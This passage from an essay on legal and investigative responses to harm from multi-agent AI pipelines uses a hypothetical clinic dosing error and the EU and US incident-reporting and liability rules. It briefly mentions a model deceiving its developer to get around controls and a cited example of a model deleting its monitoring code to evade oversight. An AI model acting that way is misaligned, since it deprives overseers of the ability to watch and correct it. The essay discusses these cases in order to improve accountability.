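Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it finds that its system caused or probably caused it. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The first report may be incomplete, so the provider can't wait until it has finished the attribution.

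The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps keep the original prompt and settings available for a replay. But the rule applies to the provider of the high-risk system, so a company that only supplied model B could still retire that model.

The rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, but Article 73 wasn't. A provider could therefore argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027.

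Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, reports are due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and should cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and an analysis of the root cause. Signatories keep this documentation for at least five years. The documentation would help an investigator if model B's developer learned of the overdose and treated it as a serious incident. The code doesn't require the developer to store every customer's requests in case they later matter.

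The American state laws are much narrower. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. A child's injury caused by a misplaced decimal point fits none of the categories.

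California's deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York's governor announced a 72-hour deadline when signing the RAISE Act in December 2025. Faster reporting helps the authorities, but it doesn't preserve the other companies' logs.

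Even the attack on Hugging Face wasn't reportable in California. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an official from the state's emergency office told lawmakers in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the state's AI law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

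Arnold and Llerena argue that such laws make a company decide whether its model was deceptive or has become more dangerous before it knows whether to report, when often only an investigation can establish this. They propose requiring reports of unexpected behaviour and safety failures even when nobody has been harmed. California may move in this direction. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that the governor ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations.

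### When nobody can identify the faulty component

An injured person normally has to prove who caused the harm. If the clinic's log is missing, the suppliers of the research, writing and editing agents can each blame the others.

Courts have dealt with similar problems. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court held each liable unless he could show that the shot wasn't his. The parent could try this argument against two of the suppliers, but it works only if both were careless. A supplier whose agent only reworded a sentence may have done nothing wrong.

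Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the full amount from any party liable for the same harm. If the clinic and the writing agent's supplier are both liable for €90,000, the parent can collect all of it from the clinic. If a court later assigns two-thirds of the liability to the supplier, the clinic can recover €60,000 from it. If the supplier is bankrupt or the clinic can't prove the supplier's share, the clinic bears the loss, but the child still gets the money.

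The parent may be able to hold the clinic liable without involving the suppliers. The clinic gave parents a leaflet with a dangerous dose, and ordinary negligence law requires it to take reasonable care over what it tells them. It chose the agents, wrote their instructions and decided how much time staff had for checking. Employers are also usually liable for their employees' carelessness at work. For high-risk systems, Article 26 will add a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clinic that expected an untrained employee to check forty leaflets an hour would struggle to meet that standard.

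### The new Product Liability Directive

Suppose the clinic is in the EU and first used its pipeline in January 2027. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products marketed or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes a product so much that it counts as new. According to Lexis+, a legal research service, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025, so this directive will be the main EU standard for harm from AI products.

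Under the directive, the parent has to prove that a product was defective, that the child was harmed, and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect.

The parent's biggest obstacle may be showing that a product was involved. Software is a product under the directive, even if it runs in the cloud, but information is not. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A claim based on the leaflet's text would probably fail for the same reason, so the parent would have to argue that the software that produced the text was defective. The directive doesn't settle whether harm from an agent's wrong answer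 counts as harm from software or from information.

If a court accepted the argument, several companies could be liable:

- *The clinic.* The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, which might cover a clinic that assembled its own pipeline. A manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it built in.
- *The supplier of the writing agent.* It is liable if its agent was a defective component, unless it proves that the defect came from the pipeline's design or the clinic's instructions.
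- *The developer of model B.* The same rule applies, but developers who supply free, open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt. The clinic would still be liable for a product that contained such a model.

The employee who approved the leaflet isn't liable under the directive, which applies to businesses in the supply chain. The supplier also can't reduce what it owes the parent by pointing out that the employee should have caught the error.

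### Disclosure and presumptions

The parent can't see inside the pipeline, so the directive makes proof easier. Once the parent has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to write a new document explaining the logs, and the court can require the evidence to be easy to understand. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can restrict access to trade secrets.

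In some situations, the court also presumes part of the case unless the defendant disproves it.

| Situation | What the court presumes | The leaflet case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant doesn't disclose evidence as required | The product was defective | The supplier refuses to hand over the writing agent's log |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective | Missing logging functions count only if a law required them |
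| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The product was defective | A tenfold conversion error might qualify |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm | An overdose is a typical result of a wrong dose |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | The parent doesn't have to explain how model B works |

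In a claim against the clinic as manufacturer, the parent could therefore win by showing that the pipeline as a whole was probably defective. The clinic and its suppliers would then have to work out among themselves which component had failed. If the clinic can't show that the writing agent was at fault, it can't recover its costs from the agent's supplier. The clinic may also have agreed by contract not to seek those costs, which the directive allows when the software supplier is a small business.

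These rules give companies a mixed incentive to keep records. A defendant has to disclose only the evidence it has, so one that routinely deletes its logs may avoid the first presumption, though the last might still help the parent. The AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months, but the parent has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable, with an outer limit in most cases of ten years after the product reached the market. A company that wants to defend itself, or to recover money from a supplier, should therefore keep its logs much longer than six months.

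The directive's disclosure rules also don't cover companies outside the lawsuit. If the parent sues only the clinic, national law determines whether the parent can get model B's logs from its developer.

### Finding the cause or deciding in advance who pays

Lawmakers can make liability depend on which component failed, or they can fix it in advance on the deployer or developer whatever the cause.

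One reason to attribute harm precisely is to prevent more of it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes code meant to monitor it. If the model was only confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a person approves them may be enough, but a model deliberately evading oversight would get around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive measures. In the leaflet case, a weakness in model B's conversions could endanger patients at other clinics. Only model B's developer can correct it, and making the first clinic pay doesn't warn the developer or the other clinics.

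Precise attribution also seems fairer, because a supplier whose agent found the right dose shouldn't have to pay for another company's error. Suppliers have more reason to test their agents if they expect to pay only for their own mistakes.

The case against relying on attribution is that investigators often can't establish it. Even EMFA, one of the better methods for reading logs, identified the wrong step in half of the short logs. A thorough inquiry can also cost more than the harm did, and an injured child would have to wait while companies argued about missing records.

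The "problem of many hands", a phrase the political theorist Dennis Thompson used in 1980 about decisions by public officials, makes this worse. The Therac-25 overdoses illustrated it. In a pipeline, the clinic may have relied on the supplier's tests, the supplier on the model's developer, and the developer on customers to check the output. If each behaved fairly reasonably, even precise attribution may leave no one sufficiently at fault to have to pay.

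Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She recommended strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, for defective consumer software. She also argued for keeping compensation separate from accountability. A company can pay a victim without anyone explaining what went wrong, and several people can be accountable for an error even if only one company pays.

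Fixing liability in advance means choosing who will bear it. The deployer chooses the agents, knows how people will use the output and can add a check. But a small deployer, such as a clinic producing leaflets, can't inspect a model's training and may not be able to pay for a serious injury. A large developer can improve the model and buy insurance, but it can't stop the clinic from removing every check on its leaflets. If the developer always paid, careless deployers would have less reason to change.

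The SAFE AI Act, a US bill still in discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The attack on Hugging Face seems to be the kind of case its drafters have in mind, and under such a rule it would hardly matter which of the hundreds of agents had acted first. A conversion error in a leaflet would less clearly count as an action against the child. Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

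Neither approach by itself protects the person nearest to the error. The employee's approval is easier to find in the log and understand than a flaw in model B's training, so an investigator looking for a precise cause may stop at the employee. A rule that made whoever approved the output responsible would be worse, because companies could hire someone on low pay to approve outputs. Fixed liability should fall on organisations that can change the system, as it does in the EU directive.

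For the leaflet, I expect it would work best if the clinic compensated the child without waiting for the attribution, and the companies then used the attribution to repair the pipeline and divide the cost. But an insurer may settle quickly and nobody may look for the cause, so someone needs a duty to investigate that doesn't depend on a lawsuit.

### What independent investigators would need

METR wants independent researchers to lead in-depth investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them thoroughly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the agents deceived people. They would then look for causes in training, such as reinforcement learning that rewarded similar behaviour.

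A full investigation requires much more access than a copy of the logs. METR asks for the ability to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Investigators would also search the training data to see how often similar behaviour had occurred. Ideally, someone would retrain a model without part of that data to test whether the behaviour disappeared. METR says this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

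Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan proposed a framework for agent incidents in 2025 that would also suit smaller cases. It divides the possible causes into three groups, which for the leaflet might look like this:

- *System factors* come from how developers built and trained the agent. Model B may be unreliable at converting units.
- *Contextual factors* come from the situation. The research note used micrograms, while the leaflet needed milligrams.
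- *Cognitive factors* concern how the agent handled the task. The writing agent may have misread the unit, or read it correctly and miscalculated.

Several factors can contribute to one incident, so the framework lets an investigator identify more than one. To tell these factors apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about its tools. The framework therefore covers what an incident report should contain and what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

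One critic commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted the Hugging Face inquiry to be more like an air-accident investigation, and suggested that the law should compel AI companies to accept outside investigators once an incident passes a set level of severity. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence and publishes its own conclusions. It can't fine anyone, and US law keeps those conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. International rules likewise make preventing accidents, rather than assigning blame, the sole purpose of an air-accident investigation. People may speak more openly as a result, but an injured person still needs separate evidence to sue.

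Large aircraft have to carry flight recorders, but no equivalent rule covers most AI pipelines. Crash investigators can also examine a wreck without collecting large amounts of private data, whereas an agent's full context may contain patients' records, passwords or a company's plans. A board that investigates AI incidents would therefore need a rule requiring pipelines to keep records, and strict limits on who can read them.

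Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping everything. The clinic could redact and encrypt the stored context, and delete it after a fixed period unless someone reports an incident. Redaction has to leave the dose and the unit intact, or the record will be useless for this case. Trade secrets are easier to handle, since an investigator can study training data on the developer's premises and publish only the findings. But the developer shouldn't decide which findings are secret.

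Cost is a good reason not to investigate every error this way. The computing alone for the Hugging Face inquiry was worth far more than a clinic could spend on a leaflet. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies send a brief notice first and a fuller report later, and combining reports of less urgent incidents. For most errors, the clinic's own replays and an outside reviewer would be enough. If several clinics reported the same conversion error, a regulator would have good reason to demand access to model B.
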